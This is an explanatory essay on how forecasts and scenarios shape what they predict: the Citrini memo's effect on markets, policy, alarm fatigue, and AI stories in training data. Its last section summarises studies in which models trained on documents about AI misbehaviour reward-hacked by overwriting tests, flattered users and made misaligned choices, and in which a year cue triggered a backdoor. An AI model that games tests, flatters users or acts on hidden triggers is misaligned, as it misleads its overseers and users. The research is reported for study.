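When many people act on the same scenario, they can help cause or prevent the events it describes. An investor who reads one and comes to expect a slump may sell shares the same morning. Someone who reads about a frozen investment fund may ask for their money back early, and enough such requests would freeze a real fund. But a scenario about a benefits office that can't pay anyone may persuade a real office to keep a manual backup, which makes that failure less likely.

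Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AI are reflexive in this way. Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed progress up, while gloomier ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. It began as an observation, but the American chip industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and each company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

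Chip companies planned to meet Moore's Law because they wanted it to hold, but nobody plans to bring about a slump. A story of collapse is therefore most likely to be self-fulfilling where people gain by getting out before everyone else, as in a bank run.

Reflexivity also makes it harder to publish an accurate probability. Suppose officials prepare more when a forecast is more alarming, so that the true chance of a failure is 40% minus half the published figure. If a forecaster publishes 40%, the true chance drops to 20%. The only figure that stays accurate after publication is about 27%. Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that such a figure exists under fairly general conditions, as long as people's reactions don't jump. To find it, though, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

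### The Citrini memo, 22 to 24 February 2026

Investors were already nervous about AI before the memo came out. Software companies' shares had fallen almost 30% since October 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026). *US stocks rise as tech shares rebound, financials gain* (Mikolajczak and Agarwal, 2026) describes a sell-off earlier in February that had spread to brokerages and trucking companies and given the main American indices their worst week since mid-November.

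Citrini Research published the memo on Sunday 22 February. On Monday, Anthropic wrote in a blog post that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, then warned of bankruptcies among software companies. *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, by Vlastelica and Ford, gives this order of events and lists the falls in share prices. Among the companies named in the memo, DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone fell by at least 6%, and Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo fell by at least 4%. IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000.

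Prices partly recovered on Tuesday. The index figures below come from Newser's *Dow Drops 822 Points After Trump Ramps Up New Tariffs* (2026) and WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/24/2026* (2026). The IBM figures come from Fortune (2026), and those for a large fund of software shares come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Share of Monday's loss regained |
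|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −71.76 points (1.0%) | +53.32 points (0.8%) | 74% |
| Dow Jones | −821.91 points (1.7%) | +370.44 points (0.8%) | 45% |
| Software fund | nearly −5.0% | +1.9% | about 36% |
| IBM | −13.1% | +2.7% | about 18% |

McLean (2026), in *Will AI Doom Us All?*, puts Monday's loss at some $700 billion, almost all of it in the first hour of trading, but doesn't give a source for the figure. It is close to the whole market's loss that day. The S&P 500 fell 1.04%, and the same fall across all listed American companies, worth roughly $67 trillion, comes to about $700 billion. Attributing all of that loss to the memo assumes that no other news affected prices.

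### How much of the fall the memo caused

Investors also had other news to react to. The Supreme Court had just ruled that President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs were illegal, and Trump had responded with a new global tariff of 10%, which he soon raised to 15%. Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, blames Monday's panic on both the tariffs and the memo, "one real and one fictitious". Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* also cites rising tension between the United States and Iran.

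The timing doesn't show whether the memo drove the market. The memo had been public since Sunday, so if it alone had been responsible, the S&P 500 should have opened lower. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood*, was surprised that the index opened roughly flat and even rose briefly. But investors may have needed time to read the 7,000-word memo, or may have waited to see what others did.

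The pattern of losses points more clearly towards AI. A tariff should hurt a shop that sells imported goods more than a card company, yet Walmart rose 2.3% while American Express fell 7.2%. The memo had specifically named payments, software and private credit, and all three sectors fell sharply (Newsquawk, 2026). McLean observes that Mastercard, DoorDash and Blackstone seemed to have nothing in common except being mentioned in the memo.

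This is suggestive, but Citrini named companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and investors worried about AI for other reasons would have sold the same shares. Share prices of related companies also tend to move together, so a fall in software shares can drag down the funds that lend to software companies. Journalists looking for the memo's effects would naturally start with named companies whose shares had fallen, but a fair test would also include any named companies whose shares hadn't.

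Economists usually approach this kind of problem with an event study, which estimates how far a share moved beyond what the market's own movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it usually responds to the market. If American Express has no drift and a β of 1.2, the market's fall of 1.04% explains about 1.2 percentage points of its fall. The other 6 percentage points are abnormal, but they reflect anything else that affected American Express that day as well as the memo. To isolate the memo's effect, a researcher could compare the companies it named with close competitors it left out, minute by minute.

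Nobody seems to have published such a study of the memo, but *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) measures the effect of Anthropic's COBOL news over the same days. The average abnormal return over the three trading days centred on 24 February was −6.4% for IBM and seven other companies that sell services for old computer systems, and −2.6% for 16 financial companies that rely on such systems.

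Gong calls the exercise exploratory, and the causes are hard to separate. The study counts the losses of American Express and Capital One towards the COBOL news because both are in its financial group, but the memo also named them. Gong also measured abnormal returns against seven software and infrastructure companies, whose share prices may also have fallen because of fears about AI. If so, the combined effect of the AI news was larger than these figures show.

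The memo probably caused a good part of the fall in the shares of DoorDash and the card companies, but little of the fall in IBM, which had bad news of its own. It is unknown how much the memo contributed to the fall in the whole market. The Financial Times, as quoted by Edwards, hedged its claim that blog posts now cause large moves in shares, adding "or at least where people think that they do".

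Tuesday's recovery is no easier to interpret. AMD announced a large deal to supply Meta with chips, and Anthropic announced partnerships that suggested its tools might work alongside existing software instead of replacing it. Prices may have risen because of this news rather than because investors stopped believing the memo.

Earlier data give little sign that investors consistently treated AI job losses as a risk to their shares. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) analysed 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and sorted their content into four kinds of AI risk, one of which was social, economic and environmental harm, including job losses. Shares that were sensitive to this news didn't reliably earn a different return from others. Only news about misinformation had a reliable link to returns, and peaks in that category mostly reflected news about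 regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. The study's data end before the memo, and it tests for lasting differences in returns, so it doesn't rule out a brief sell-off.

### Whether falling shares could make the story true

The memo could have fulfilled itself only if the sell-off had helped cause the slump. Goldman Sachs estimated on 24 February that a 10% fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter would reduce American growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point. By the same ratio, a lasting 1% fall would reduce growth by about 0.05 points, but the S&P 500 regained most of its loss within a day.

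Private credit is a more plausible route. By the end of 2025, according to the BIS, private credit funds had lent over $500 billion, or 19% of their direct loans, to companies that rent out software. As worries about AI grew, more investors asked for their money back and some funds restricted withdrawals. A fund that has to repay its investors has less to lend, so a software company may be unable to renew its loan even if it hasn't yet lost any customers to AI. Investors who expect this have a reason to withdraw before others do. The memo may have encouraged some withdrawals, but the listed funds most exposed to software had been doing worse than others since October, months before it appeared.

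A scenario can also move markets through its author's investments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, founded a hedge fund of the same name in 2024. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes how the fund borrowed to bet on a single thesis, that human-level AI was plausible by about 2027. The fund bought shares in chip, data-centre and power companies, and bet against software companies. Such purchases support the share prices of the companies building AI, which makes it easier for them to raise money.

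In a two-week sell-off in the summer of 2026, many AI-related shares fell by 30% or more, and the fund's lenders demanded more collateral. The fund had to sell all its publicly traded shares at a discount, and its assets under management fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion. It was still well up on the year because it had kept its private holdings, including a stake in Anthropic. The forced sale is weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive, because a fund that has borrowed money may have to sell before a correct forecast comes true.

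### Attention and decisions in government

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had recently interviewed about *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, since China might not pause as well. In the scenario, the oversight committee keeps using Agent-4 for much the same reason. In July 2025 the administration published a national AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. There is no public sign that the scenario changed American policy in the direction Kokotajlo wanted.

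An older case offers stronger evidence. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether this could really happen. Vessey consulted people who knew the real systems and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The government acted on that answer rather than on the film itself, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

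Decisions are harder to trace to the official AI scenarios. GO-Science built its five futures so that British departments could test policies against them, and the workshop in Ottawa produced recommendations. Both took officials' time and money, unlike a politician's passing mention. But a department that tests a policy may find that the policy needs no change, or may ignore the result. The link to decisions was clearer for the American national planning scenarios of the 2000s, because the government drew its list of required capabilities directly from them.

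A scenario can also get an official's attention without creating any urgency. Within days of the memo, Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called it "an interesting piece of science fiction" that broke basic rules of economic accounting, as Claims Journal reported. Salman Ahmed of the investment firm Fidelity International expected politicians to protect workers if AI started to displace them. If he is right, the memo could help prevent what it predicts, but only if politicians believe the danger is real.

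### When alarms repeat

Shortly after the memo appeared, The Business Times' *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is* argued that people faced with too many conflicting apocalyptic scenarios stop trying to tell which ones matter. They might then miss a real warning. The column also criticized labels like "a scenario, not a prediction" for letting writers make improbable claims without having to defend them.

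The column offers no evidence that this is happening with AI, but researchers have studied the same worry about tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different rates of false alarms. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found a weaker effect in an experiment on weather decisions. Participants trusted forecasts less after many false alarms, but modest changes in their number had little effect on participants' decisions. Giving participants the probability of bad weather helped more.

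People can rarely check an AI scenario as quickly or clearly as a tornado warning, which covers a small area for less than an hour. If ten scenarios each describe an event with a 10% chance of happening, about nine should fail to happen even if every estimate is perfect, and an audience that never saw the probabilities may count those nine as false alarms. Citrini's memo gave no probability, so readers who remember only its date may decide in June 2028 whether it was right based on a single unemployment figure.

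Successful warnings can look like false alarms. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Few important systems failed, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. They were probably partly right, since countries that spent much less also had few problems, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

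To limit alarm fatigue, writers of AI scenarios can follow LeClerc and Joslyn and state a probability, even a rough one. They can also say in advance which events would show that the danger was receding. Chen's stress test lists such events for the displacement spiral, so readers can check them one by one.

### Stories in the training data

Scenarios also become training data for AI systems. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which includes novels about murderous computers, research papers on misalignment and probably *AI 2027*. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a text. Further training then teaches it to answer as an AI assistant. If most of the AI systems described in its training data deceive their makers, the model may have learned that AI assistants behave this way. Alex Turner,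 an AI safety researcher, popularised the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" for this hypothesis in 2025.

The mechanism requires a model that can turn a description into behaviour. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained models on statements about invented chatbots, for example that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin's answers. When the researchers later asked a model to respond as Pangolin, it often did so in German. This worked only when the training data described Pangolin in many different wordings, which suggests that one famous scenario matters less than an idea repeated in thousands of texts.

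In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reading about reward hacking makes models more likely to do it. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by rewriting the test that checks a program. They trained some models on invented documents saying that Claude often does this, and others on documents saying that it never does. Neither set showed how to do it. Models trained on the first set flattered users more and sometimes tried to overwrite tests. Further training like that of a commercial model removed the worst of this behaviour, though subtler effects could remain.

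Both studies trained already pretrained models on additional documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The models' training data differed in what it included about AI. The team then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one.

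A model trained on ordinary internet text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI to the training data raised the rate to 51%, filtering out most discussion of AI lowered it to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The differences shrank after the models were trained further as assistants, but they didn't disappear.

This is the best evidence so far for the hypothesis, because the team controlled what the models read from the start. It also suggests that additional doom stories have a fairly small effect. They raised the figure by six percentage points, while good examples lowered it by 36. Perhaps the ordinary text already contained so many stories of hostile AI that more added little.

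The experiment has limits. The models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and picking an action from a list is much easier than carrying out a deception over weeks. The extra documents described dilemmas similar to those in the test, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that type of question. Companies also put far more work into training their assistants than this team could, which might remove more of the effect or introduce other bad behavior. The sensitivity to graders that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 grew during reinforcement learning, after pretraining had ended, so stories about AI can't be the only source of misalignment.

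A model may also learn a story in training but act on it only when something in a prompt triggers it. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to answer like the protective Terminator of the later films. When they told the model the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it answered in line with the killer robot's goals instead, although their training data contained no such answers. The model had evidently learned the plot in pretraining. The researchers set out to create this effect, so the result shows that such a trigger is possible but not that ordinary models contain one.

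Officials and researchers use stories about hostile AI to prepare for catastrophe, and a model that had never read about deception might be worse at spotting it in another model. Some people nonetheless conclude that writers should stop publishing such stories, or at least mark them so that developers can leave them out of training data. Developers can add accounts of well-behaved AI to that data without asking anyone to write less about catastrophe. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding these accounts helped more than removing all discussion of AI.
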